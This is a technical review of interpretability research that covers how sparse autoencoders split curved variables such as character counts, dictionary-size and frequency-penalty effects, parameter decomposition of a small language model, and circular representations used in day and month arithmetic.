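The best-studied real example is a language model's count of the characters in the current line, which it needs to predict line breaks in fixed-width text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a paper from Anthropic, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on prose rewrapped at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters. The model learned each width from the preceding lines and usually predicted the breaks correctly by the third line.

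The researchers used a dictionary of 10 million features and averaged each feature's activity at every character count. Ten of these features together cover the range of counts. For example, one is active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. The ranges overlap, so for most counts, two features are active. The ranges also widen as the count grows.

Averaging the activations at each of the 150 counts gave 150 points along a twisting curve. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance between these points. Reconstructions from the ten features followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the features' directions. The points lie at similar distances from the origin, the condition under which the toy SAEs split a circle.

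Interventions showed that the network uses the six-dimensional space. Removing it had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a line break. Replacing its contents with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports similar evidence from a small transformer trained to predict line breaks at a single width. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training, and the model began to predict accurately at the same time as an ordered curve for the count appeared.

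The researchers describe the count subspace as densely active, although each feature covers only part of the range. If about two of the ten features are active at a time, each is active about 20% of the time on average in this line-wrapped text. They could well be active less often in a mixture of ordinary documents, so whether they count as dense may depend on the text used.

Dictionaries of different sizes learned features with very similar ranges, which is evidence against unlimited splitting here. The researchers suggest that the start of the line, where the count is near zero, anchors the first feature and, through it, the rest. Some splitting did occur along another variable. Of three features that covered roughly 20 to 45 characters, one was active at every line width, another responded more strongly on long lines, and the third responded more strongly near the end of the line.

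The ten features and the curve contain nearly the same information, but some parts of the computation are much simpler to describe with the curve. To detect that a line is nearly full, an attention head rotates the curve for the count so that it lines up, at a small offset, with a similar curve for the line width. The head then responds strongly whenever the count is slightly below the width. Describing the same operation with features requires a table of interactions between every count feature and every width feature. The researchers call this added complexity a "complexity tax".

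They first trained probes for the quantities they expected to find and made little progress, partly because they didn't know which quantities the model represented separately. They then used the sparse features to work out what to look for. Splitting a variable into many features can therefore be a good way to discover it, even when those features are a poor final description of it.

### Fragmented curves in Llama 3.1 8B

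Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined more variables and more SAE designs. They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a curved variable:

- Capture: a small, fixed group of latents, no larger than the number of dimensions the curve occupies, rebuilds every point.
- Shattering: different latents cover different regions, with little overlap.
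- Dilution: many overlapping latents take part, and no small group is sufficient.

To capture an always-present variable well, a dictionary has to use the same group of latents at every point. These latents are therefore dense, meaning active on nearly every token, or on about half if they come in opposite pairs. A dictionary without dense latents would have broken the variable into pieces.

Bhalla and colleagues first built artificial data from 48 known shapes in 128 dimensions, with four shapes present at a time. When they set a very low limit on active latents in TopK SAEs, unrelated shapes shared latents. A very high limit produced redundant latents, and compact capture was most common at intermediate limits. They then trained five types of SAE on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on variables such as temperature, age, colour, weekday and year. For each variable, they added latents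 one at a time, choosing those that best rebuilt its curve. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupied, so these SAEs mostly diluted the variables.

Individual latents responded to limited regions. When the variable was the year, most SAEs learned some latents for the last digit, each active on one year in every ten, and others for the decade. Position could similarly be described with 32 latents for the block and another 32 for the place within it. Each of the 64 latents would have a density of 3.1%, and two would be active per token, but specifying the position would still take 10 bits.

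Across all latents, individual matches between SAEs were weak, but the coordinates that the latents jointly gave to points on a known curve matched closely. This supports treating the curve as a more stable unit than the individual latent. However, the test used curves that the researchers had already chosen, from prompts written to vary one quantity at a time, so it doesn't show how much of an SAE's dictionary consists of fragments of such curves.

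### Larger dictionaries and the search for atomic units

If splitting stopped at some dictionary size, the latents at that size might be the natural parts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks into smaller ones). They mainly studied a series of eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 small with the same penalty.

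| Dictionary size | L0 | Average density | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 4.6% | 2.72 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 0.71% | 1.63 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 0.045% | 1.14 |

The average density (L0 divided by dictionary size) falls about a hundredfold. The smaller error suggests that the larger dictionaries contain some new information, but density doesn't show how much of the change comes from that and how much from finer splitting.

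Leask and colleagues tested latents from a larger SAE by adding them to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If an added latent lowers the reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it raises the error, the combined SAE represents the same thing twice, and the new latent should replace an old one instead. For GPT-2, a cosine similarity of 0.7 between decoder directions roughly separated the two groups.

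Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding the unmatched latents to the smallest SAE lowered its error by almost 10%, so the smallest SAE was incomplete. Similar additions also helped at each of the next three sizes compared.

A larger dictionary can still miss most of the features. In an artificial test with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features, the most frequent ones.

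The latents that did have matches raised doubts about atomicity. Some resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as if the larger one had combined them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with objects that come in three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two per object. A larger one can learn nine, one for each combination such as "blue square", and use only one per object. If all combinations are equally common, each latent is active for 33% of objects in the small SAE and 11% in the larger one. Specifying an object takes log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, in both cases. The larger SAE is sparser in both latents per object and how often each latent is active, but it obscures the fact that colour and shape vary separately.

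To look for such combinations in real SAEs, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions. Theirs had 2,304 meta-latents for the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE, with about four active per direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To test whether the breakdowns made sense, they gave a language model explanations of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

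The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries. Many latents in the large dictionary are therefore approximate sums of latents in a small one. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest could be noise or information specific to Einstein that the parts don't capture. The breakdown also describes only directions, so it doesn't show whether later layers respond to the Einstein latent as a unit or to each part separately.

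Dictionaries of the same size were much more consistent, with 94% of latents in one having a close match in another. Training at one size can therefore give repeatable units that differ from those at the next size. Leask and colleagues conclude that no size is canonical and recommend choosing one to suit the task. Their tests didn't yield a general rule for this choice, because the effect of dictionary size on how well a single latent could predict labelled properties of a text differed between datasets. They studied only two language models and didn't include the very largest SAEs.

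### A penalty on frequent latents

If a larger dictionary can remove density by splitting, a training penalty can do so deliberately. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a penalty against frequent latents in JumpReLU SAEs. The ordinary penalty depends only on the sum of the latents' densities, and the new one adds a term for their squares. If pᵢ is the density of latent i, it has the form

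Σ pᵢ + (1/p₀) Σ pᵢ²

The constant p₀ sets the density at which the second term equals the first. The penalty stays almost the same for rare latents but becomes much larger for very frequent ones.

The argument for the penalty is that a meaningless latent does more harm the more often it is active. A plain average of interpretability scores ignores this because it counts every latent equally. Smith and colleagues give the extreme example of a dictionary that would score well on average but be useless, because most of its latents respond to particular pairs of tokens and a small remainder does all the reconstruction. They therefore recommend weighting each latent's score by how often the latent is active.

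Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one layer of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The penalty removed nearly all of the high-frequency latents and slightly reduced accuracy, but reconstruction remained competitive with TopK and Gated SAEs. They scored interpretability by having a language model explain each latent and then predict its activity from the explanation. The unweighted scores showed no clear pattern. The frequency-weighted scores tended to be better than with the ordinary penalty, though Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0. At high L0, the scores for the new SAEs rose as more latents became active, and the researchers can't explain why.

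A commenter on the post objected that the penalty could break up latents that jointly span a dense subspace or a common multi-dimensional feature, which would make the dictionary less faithful. They also asked why the spread of densities should matter, when the ordinary penalty is at least connected to the number of bits needed to describe the activations.

The position example shows how strongly the new penalty favors splitting. With p₀ at 0.1, the penalty is 11 for the single latent, 1.31 for the 32 blocks and 1.01 for the 1,024 separate positions. The ordinary penalty is 1 for all three. All three carry the same information, so the difference comes entirely from how the dictionary divides the variable.

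Smith and colleagues had already acknowledged most of this in their post, warning that the penalty may just split frequent latents into rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret, and that some frequent latents may be meaningful. In reply to the comment, they agreed that something like this was plausible and said they had shared the penalty as an idea for others to develop. But they defended ad hoc training methods as acceptable as long as the evaluation measures what researchers care about. The commenter agreed but doubted that automated interpretability scores measure this.

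The remaining disagreement is about the evaluation, and the published results don't settle it. The penalty could have split the dense latents even though the rest of the density distribution looked much the same afterward. If the dictionary originally had about 80 dense latents and each became ten rarer ones, the 800 new latents would be only 0.6% of the total and would barely show. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found a subspace that recurs across training runs, though the individual latents don't, which fits the commenter's suspicion. A direct check would be whether groups of latents in the new SAE span the old dense subspace and reconstruct the same variance there. If they do, the penalty has split the variables instead of removing an artefact.

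### Description length as a way to choose

A criterion for granularity has to distinguish between dictionaries that reconstruct equally well. L0 can't do this for position, because it is 1 in every version. Even the correct L0 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to find would not determine the number of blocks. For colours and shapes, minimizing L0 selects the nine combinations, which is the less informative answer.

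Description length does better in both cases if it includes the dictionary. The total is

dictionary bits + tokens × (bits for the active latents + bits for the remaining error)

At 16 bits per number, storing each direction in a space of 2,304 dimensions takes 36,864 bits. Encoding position takes 10 bits per token whether it is split into 1, 32 or 1,024 latents, so using fewer latents takes fewer bits in total. For the same reason, six latents for colour and shape take fewer bits than nine.

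The preference becomes weaker as the amount of text grows, because the dictionary is counted only once. The dictionary with 1,024 positions adds about 3,800 bits per token over 10,000 tokens, but only 0.04 over a billion. If errors are normally distributed, reducing the squared error along a single direction by about 5% saves roughly 0.04 bits per token. A finer dictionary that fits a curve slightly better could easily make up for the bits it adds, so with enough text this criterion may favour the splitting it was meant to prevent.

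The result also depends on what a description may contain. Suppose the character count lay on a curve in a six-dimensional subspace of a 2,304-dimensional space. Specifying the directions of ten latents would take 23,040 numbers. Specifying the curve with six directions and the coordinates of all 150 points would take 14,724, and each count could then be recorded as a single number. A format that allows only sums of fixed directions can't express this shorter description.

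Counting the bits needed to explain the network's computation, instead of its activations, would avoid the problem with long texts. An explanation of how the attention head compares count with line width is the same length however many tokens the head processes. If both curves occupy six dimensions, a 6 × 6 matrix of 36 numbers describes the comparison. Ten features for each quantity require a table of 100 interactions, and a separate feature for each of 150 values requires 22,500. Finer splitting therefore makes the explanation longer, regardless of the amount of text. But counting these bits requires knowing which later operations use the variable, and an SAE fitted to activations alone doesn't provide that information. Methods that split a network's weights start from the operations, and some require that the network still work when unneeded parts are removed, which can prevent this kind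 of splitting.

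## Splitting weights instead of activations

An SAE describes a network's activations, which are the results of its computation. Parameter decomposition instead splits up the weights, which carry out the computation and stay the same on every token. It then tries to identify which parts the network needs on each token. A dense part is one that the network needs on most tokens, which researchers can test by removing it.

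Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this approach to a whole small language model. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a subcomponent. It computes the number v·x from the input x and outputs u multiplied by that number. For example, if v is (1, 0) and u is (2, 1), the input (3, 5) gives the number 3 and the output (6, 3). Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, so all its outputs lie along a single line. A 768 × 768 matrix contains 589,824 numbers, but the u and v of one subcomponent together contain only 1,536. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate mechanisms that overlap in superposition.

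The correcting component Δ is the part of the original matrix that the subcomponents leave out, so the subcomponents and Δ always sum exactly to that matrix. Δ can have any rank and could hide a good deal of computation. Training therefore pushes it towards zero, and the method treats it as never necessary to the network.

### Causal importance

For every token and subcomponent, a second network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. Removing the subcomponent would change the model's output if g is 1, but if g is 0, researchers can remove it partly or completely without changing the output. Training makes these values as small as possible while keeping the output close to the original.

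A subcomponent can be active without being important. One subcomponent in layer 1 of the model responds strongly to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs. It is important mainly when "it", "there" or "here" comes earlier, as in "there is", because it affects the output only in combination with another subcomponent that responds to those words. After "he" or "they" it is usually just as active, but removing it makes no difference. A subcomponent's density therefore measures how often it is important, not how often it is active.

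To check the predicted values, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply each subcomponent by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g)r, with r anywhere between 0 and 1

A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can be scaled by any factor from 0 to 1, independently of the others. The output should stay nearly the same for every choice of the r values, so the unimportant subcomponents must be removable in any combination.

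This is a much stricter requirement than being able to remove them all at once. Suppose part A raises the score of some token by 5 and part B lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only A lowers the score by 5, and removing only B raises it by 5. A test that removed both together would classify both as unimportant, while under the stricter requirement both are important on that token. Delisle and Tan's pairs of tilted latents have the same property. VPD counts both members of such a pair, so training discourages decompositions that contain cancelling parts that the network itself doesn't have.

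Thousands of subcomponents have too many combinations to test them all, so training uses some random masks and some adversarial ones. For the adversarial masks, an optimiser adjusts the r values to make the output as wrong as possible.

### Why cutting a mechanism into narrow copies is costly

Splitting position into many narrow latents can work for an SAE, but a similar split fails for weights. Suppose a network multiplies a token's position by a weight of 1, and we try to replace that weight with four copies, one for each quarter of the text. At position 8, the output should be 8.

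| Decomposition | Output with only one part on | Output with two copies on and Δ off | Output with all copies on and Δ off |
|---|---|---|---|
| one part of weight 1, Δ = 0 | 8 | – | 8 |
| four copies of weight 1, Δ = −3 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| four copies of weight ¼, Δ = 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Each copy of weight 1 has a density of 25% instead of 100%, and the output is right if only the copy for the current quarter is switched on. But the masks may also switch on supposedly unimportant copies, which doubles or quadruples the output. Marking all four copies as important doesn't help, because Δ never counts as important and the output is 32 without it.

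The four copies, each with weight ¼, add up to the original without any correction. They give the right output only when all four are on, so all four are important on every token. This uses four parts per token instead of one, and the single part with a density of 100% is the decomposition that passes the test with the fewest active parts per token.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe copies of a mechanism that works in a plane, with each copy matching one direction of the activations. Each copy reproduces its own direction correctly, but switching on the others makes the output too long and points it in the wrong direction.

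A different term in the loss favours splitting. A single rank-one part can contain two unrelated mechanisms that the network never needs at the same time, and separating them doesn't lower a penalty that only counts important parts. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, so they added a penalty of roughly n log₂(1 + n) for a part that is important on n tokens. This penalty is 9,967 for one part that is important on 1,000 tokens, but 8,969 in total for two parts that are important on 500 tokens each.

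Like Google DeepMind's penalty on frequent latents, this rewards splitting frequent parts into rarer ones, but here the pieces must also pass the removal test. If training enforces that test well, a split lowers the loss only where the network has mechanisms that can work without each other.

### Parts in use as capacity grows

The model has 67 million parameters and four layers. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of those parameters, and started with 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 were still in use, meaning their average causal importance was above one millionth. The model needed an average of 205 of them per token.

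| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Important on an average token | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| All | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

To test whether the method splits mechanisms when it has subcomponents to spare, the researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 at every size. (This count is lower than 9,972 because it uses a different threshold, at least one activation per million tokens.) For comparison, they trained transcoders on the model's MLPs. As the transcoder dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 entries, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion.

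The count stayed flat while sparsity and accuracy stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence against splitting. The largest decomposition left about 150,000 places unused, which VPD could have filled if cutting mechanisms more finely lowered its loss.

A second comparison is less convincing. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, which has a separate dictionary for each MLP, 57% of latents had more than one close match in the larger one, which suggests that the larger dictionary had split them. Only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest. But even VPD runs that differ only in random seed resemble one another weakly. The best match for a subcomponent's output direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.48, below the 0.5 threshold for a match. Many subcomponents therefore have no match at all, so few would be expected to have more than one.

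The number of parts is therefore much more stable than the parts themselves. Whole subcomponents had an average best similarity of 0.28 between runs, compared with 0.01 before training. Latents from transcoders trained in the usual way, to predict activations, recur more reliably. When transcoders are trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, their latents recur no more reliably than VPD's subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions. So a single subcomponent, like a single dense latent, needs its own evidence before one can treat it as a mechanism of the network.

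### Two subcomponents that the network almost always needs

The best evidence of this kind concerns two subcomponents in an attention layer. In each attention head, the query matrix computes a vector from the current token and the key matrix computes one from each token it could attend to. The two vectors give a score that also depends on the distance between the tokens. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. Because both matrices are sums of subcomponents, the score is a sum over pairs:

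score(t, s) = Σ aᵢ(t) · Mᵢⱼ(t − s) · bⱼ(s)

Here aᵢ(t) is the response of query subcomponent i to the current token t, and bⱼ(s) is the response of key subcomponent j to token s. The factor Mᵢⱼ depends only on the weights and the distance.

If two subcomponents respond about equally to every token, their term depends only on distance. Suppose it contributes 3, 1 and 0 to the scores of the tokens one, two and three places back, and nothing else affects the scores. The tokens then receive 84%, 11% and 4% of the attention. Without the term, each would receive a third. A term with the same value at every distance would have no effect, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

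In layer 1, query subcomponent 316 is causally important on 96.7% of tokens and key subcomponent 329 on 99.8%. Their combined term is strongest at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. Both have their largest weights in head 1, which gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, but they also have substantial weights in other heads, where the term depends on distance in the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore proposed that the two subcomponents together produce attention to recent tokens in several heads.

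They tested this by removing query subcomponents from the layer one at a time. Without subcomponent 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any of the others made no visible difference. On individual prompts, they also subtracted only the term for 316 and 329 from the attention scores, which eliminated attention to recent tokens across those heads.

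The test on individual prompts is important because query subcomponent 316 combines with key subcomponent 119 as well as with 329. Subcomponent 119 is important on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together, 316 and 119 direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, which is useful for tasks such as closing a bracket. So attention to recent tokens comes from 316 and 329 together, and 316 alone has a more general role.

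The main reason for caution is that Bushnaq and colleagues suspect the decomposition of layer 1 is somewhat pathological. The layer has by far the fewest subcomponents in use, with only 15 in its query matrix. The interventions still show what these two subcomponents do, even if the rest of the layer is poorly decomposed, but it is less certain that each is a single mechanism. The frequency penalty favoured splitting them during training, and they remained whole. This is mild evidence that they can't be split, but the optimiser may have missed a way to split them.

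The pair shows that density does not always indicate irreducible complexity. Both subcomponents are much denser than typical dense latents, but 3,072 numbers specify both, and one sentence can describe their joint effect.

The same study contains a second candidate, with weaker evidence, in the attention output of layer 3, where a subcomponent seems to act as a constant offset. Removing it nearly destroys the model's ability to predict a closing bracket. The researchers think it mainly sets the typical size of the activations, which would make it important to many later computations without carrying information about brackets.

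### What the unimportant parts still contribute

If the decomposition were perfect, the model would work equally well with all the unimportant parts removed. It works noticeably less well.

| Parts left on | Loss | Share of training needed to reach this loss |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all subcomponents, no Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| important ones on, others partly on at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
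| only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column gives the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss. Keeping only the important parts produces a model about as good as the original was after 11.8% of its training. This percentage makes the drop in performance look larger than the loss does, because training improves a model more and more slowly. On (geometric) average, the reduced model gives the correct next token about 20% less probability than the original does.

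Leaving out Δ accounts for only 0.01 of the 0.23 increase. The rest comes from subcomponents that VPD had classified as unimportant, so together they do matter. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a figure of 10% for an SAE with 16 million latents that replaced a single layer of GPT-4, whereas VPD covers all four layers here. This comparison is only rough because the models are so different.

Transcoders trained on the final output can beat VPD under the conditions they were trained in. But some of them were trained on activations without errors from other transcoders. When each one's input included the errors of those before it, their added loss grew about tenfold, while VPD's hardly changed. This suggests that the transcoders were partly fitted to their training conditions, and that VPD's subcomponents describe computation the model itself carries out.

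The adversarial test shows a larger gap. The longer the optimiser searches for a damaging combination of masks, the further the output moves from the original.

| Search steps | Divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. Some ways of removing supposedly unimportant parts therefore make the model far worse than uniform guessing.

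A perfect score would not be desirable either. Suppose 100 circuits are idle on some token, and each adds +0.01 or −0.01 of interference to a score. With random signs, the total is typically about 0.1. If an adversary removes all the negative contributions, about 50 positive ones remain, and they add up to about 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to classify these circuits as important merely because an adversary could select them this way, so they test with a single set of masks shared across many texts. This makes it harder to exploit coincidences in any one text. They have no firm rule for how long a search a decomposition should withstand, so it is unclear how much of the damage after 160 steps comes from real mechanisms that VPD missed.

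The strictness of the test also affects the length of an explanation. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that still predicts "her" when everything else is off. Six were enough, and the probability rose to 0.895. Two of the steps are easy to follow. Some of the six carry the information that a princess is female to the next token, and others respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

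But when an adversary could switch other parts back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search for a set that could withstand the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability under attack was then 0.443. The six parts can produce the answer, but they leave out the parts that favour other words and the parts that counteract them. The rise above 0.586 was already a sign of this omission. For a prompt about closing an angle bracket, the search without the adversary kept 14 subcomponents and the search with it kept 158. A short list of sufficient parts can greatly understate how much of a network takes part in a prediction.

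### Evidence from other models and edits

The results come from one small model. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) had applied an earlier version of the method, without adversarial masks, to a toy transformer and to GPT-2 small. The toy model's task was to find an earlier marker in a sequence and copy the token after it, which requires two steps of attention. The decomposition recovered both steps. Five of the six matrices the paper describes needed only one subcomponent each, while the value matrix that carries the copied token's identity (one of 128) needed eleven.

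The GPT-2 small experiment used only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. There were 96 active subcomponents, and suppressing one or two of them made the model much less likely to name the right sport. This shows that the approach can find useful parts in a somewhat larger model, but two sentences are too few to measure how often a part is important in ordinary text. No full decomposition of a larger language model appears to have been published.

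The blog post *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* follows up on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, using the same 67-million-parameter model. It reports that changing one number, the multiplier on a subcomponent related to German, reduced the model's predictions of German text to chance level. Predictions of English got only slightly worse, and those of French and Spanish barely changed. Predictions of Italian did get worse, and a closer look indicated that the subcomponent wasn't purely German. An earlier attempt with 16 subcomponents, most of them related to foreign languages in general, had often made predictions of the other languages worse too.

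The most effective change reversed the subcomponent's sign instead of removing it. The result therefore shows that the subcomponent gives fairly precise control over German, but not that the model's German depends on it alone.

### The premise that networks don't use everything at once

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, or at least not equally. If this were false, VPD would have little basis for telling mechanisms apart, because it does so by finding tokens that require one but not the other.

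Suppose a matrix contains two circuits that read from perpendicular directions and write to perpendicular directions. The network needs each circuit on a share p of tokens, independently of the other. The correct decomposition has one part for each circuit. Rotating both pairs of directions by 45 degrees gives two other rank-one parts with the same sum, but each mixes the two circuits, so the network needs both parts whenever it needs either circuit.

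| Share of tokens that need each circuit | Important parts per token, correct split | Important parts per token, mixed split |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 1.80 | 1.98 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 1.9998 |
| 100% | 2 | 2 |

The advantage of the correct split shrinks as the circuits become denser and vanishes at 100% density. Every part then has importance 1, so the masks never remove anything and every rotation fits equally well. The advantage also vanishes at any density if the network always needs the two circuits on the same tokens.

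A reader raised this problem in a comment on the online announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, arguing that the circuits most worth understanding are probably useful on many tokens. Someone who was evidently one of the researchers replied that VPD can find parts the network needs on almost every token, citing the two subcomponents for recent tokens as proof. They conceded that many circuits in one layer would be hard to tell apart if all were used on every token. Two frequently used circuits should be separable in theory unless their use is perfectly correlated, though the optimiser might fail to separate them in practice.

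The calculation above supports both points in the reply, but it also shows why the pair of subcomponents for recent tokens is an easy case. The two are in different matrices, and most other subcomponents in layer 1 are important on only a fraction of tokens. Each of the two therefore shares its matrix with few or no equally dense subcomponents that it could mix with. The example shows that a part can be simple and always in use, but not that VPD can separate several such parts.

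The premise would have failed in this model if the network used most of its mechanisms on every token, because an accurate reconstruction would then have required many more parts. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend comparing the number of important parts with the rank of the matrices, which is typically 768 for the MLP matrices here. A count close to 768 would have meant that the decomposition simplified nothing, but an average token needed only 8.5 parts per matrix.

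Training penalises important parts and would push their number down in any network, so the low count alone doesn't establish the premise. If a network used everything at once, keeping so few parts should greatly reduce its accuracy. The observed loss of 0.23 is moderate. The model keeps most of its predictive ability with about 2% of the parts, so the premise holds approximately for this model, but some of the computation is spread over parts that VPD leaves out.

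Running VPD on a network built to use all its mechanisms on every input would be a more direct test. If VPD also returned a few parts per matrix with a similar loss there, the low count in the language model would be weak evidence about how that model works. If VPD behaved as the calculation predicts, it would return a block of parts with importance near 1, and a new random seed would change the individual parts but not the space they span. Researchers could look for the same pattern in language models, where it would indicate computation that VPD can isolate from the rest of the network but can't divide further.

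## Candidate cases of computation that cannot be separated

The best candidates for computation that can't be divided are the few known cases in which several quantities clearly act together. Such a computation can still have a short description, as XOR does, so researchers have to look for one in each case.

### Changing the day on the weekday circle

The weekday circle is hard to split because its two coordinates have meaning only together. Engels and colleagues tested whether models use this circle, and a similar one for months, to complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is".

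| Model | Weekday prompts correct | Month prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has both circles, but it does only about as well as random guessing, which would get 7 and 12 answers right. So a model can have a circle in its activations without being able to calculate with it.

In Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues took the activation at the token for the starting day or month, moved its point on the circle to the position of a different day or month, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this had almost as much effect as replacing the token's whole activation with one for the new day or month. The effect was clearest for weekdays.

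They measured the effect as the score of the original answer minus the score of the answer for the new day, so a negative number means the new answer scored higher on average. In layer 8 of Mistral, the difference was −2.58 for a circle fitted to these prompts and −2.01 for the circle they had found earlier by clustering SAE latents. When they applied the layer 8 circles to layer 6, the SAE circle still worked (−2.32), but the circle fitted to the prompts did not (0.03). They also moved the point to many positions inside and outside the circle and found that its angle encodes the day.

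These interventions show that both models read the starting day from the circle, but not how the models add the two days to it.

### Adding days as angles

One way to add days is to add angles. Let a be the angle of the starting day and b the angle for the number of days to add, at 360/7 or about 51.4 degrees per day. The coordinates of the answer are then

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

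sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

If Monday is at 0 degrees, Saturday is at 257.1 degrees, and adding two days means adding 102.9 degrees. Both angles have a cosine of −0.223. The sine is −0.975 for Saturday and 0.975 for the two days. The first formula gives 0.05 + 0.95 = 1, and the two products in the second cancel to 0. The answer is the point (1, 0), which is Monday. The formulas handle the step from Sunday to Monday without a special rule.

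These results cannot be written as a function of the starting day plus a function of the duration, for the same reason that XOR cannot be written as a sum of functions of its two inputs, so the computation is inseparable if its parts can only be added. If multiplication is also allowed, four products and two additions cover all 49 combinations of day and duration, and changing 7 to 12 gives the version for months. A computation can therefore use an inseparable feature and still have a very short description.

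Some small networks do use these formulas. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer, trained only on modular addition, whose MLP implements them on several circles at once. For large language models, Engels and colleagues found only suggestive evidence. In layer 25 of Mistral, they subtracted everything that the starting day and the duration each explained alone, and the remainder formed a clear circle for the answer. This is consistent with an algorithm that adds angles, but a circular representation of the answer doesn't show how the model computed it.

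Circles can also arise for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) points out that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. The paper proves that this symmetry produces a circle in word-embedding models, which represent each word as a vector based on its use in text.

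### Base-10 addition in Llama 3.1 8B

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. It doesn't add months by moving around the circle of months.

They first located the part of the activation that carries the result of an addition. When they copied this part from the prompt "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. The same kind of transfer worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours.

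The reverse transfer is stronger evidence. The sums 9 and 21 both lead to September, so they would be the same point on a circle of twelve months. But when Feucht and colleagues copied the results from month questions into addition prompts, the model distinguished the two sums. It output either the expected sum or that sum plus 100 in more than 60% of cases, and it never output a month. The researchers also found no reliable circle for the answer before layers 22 to 25 at the position where the answer forms, although the model had already combined the inputs in layer 18.

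They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%.

The 28 neurons do work with circles, but these repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. For example, 4 and 14 share a position on the circle of 10 but not on the circle of 20. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had already proposed that language models add ordinary numbers by combining such periodic representations. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two readings of the activation. In about 17 of the 28, one reading follows the starting month, day or hour and the other follows the number to add. The angle formulas need this kind of product, but Feucht and colleagues don't show that the neurons compute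 exactly those formulas.

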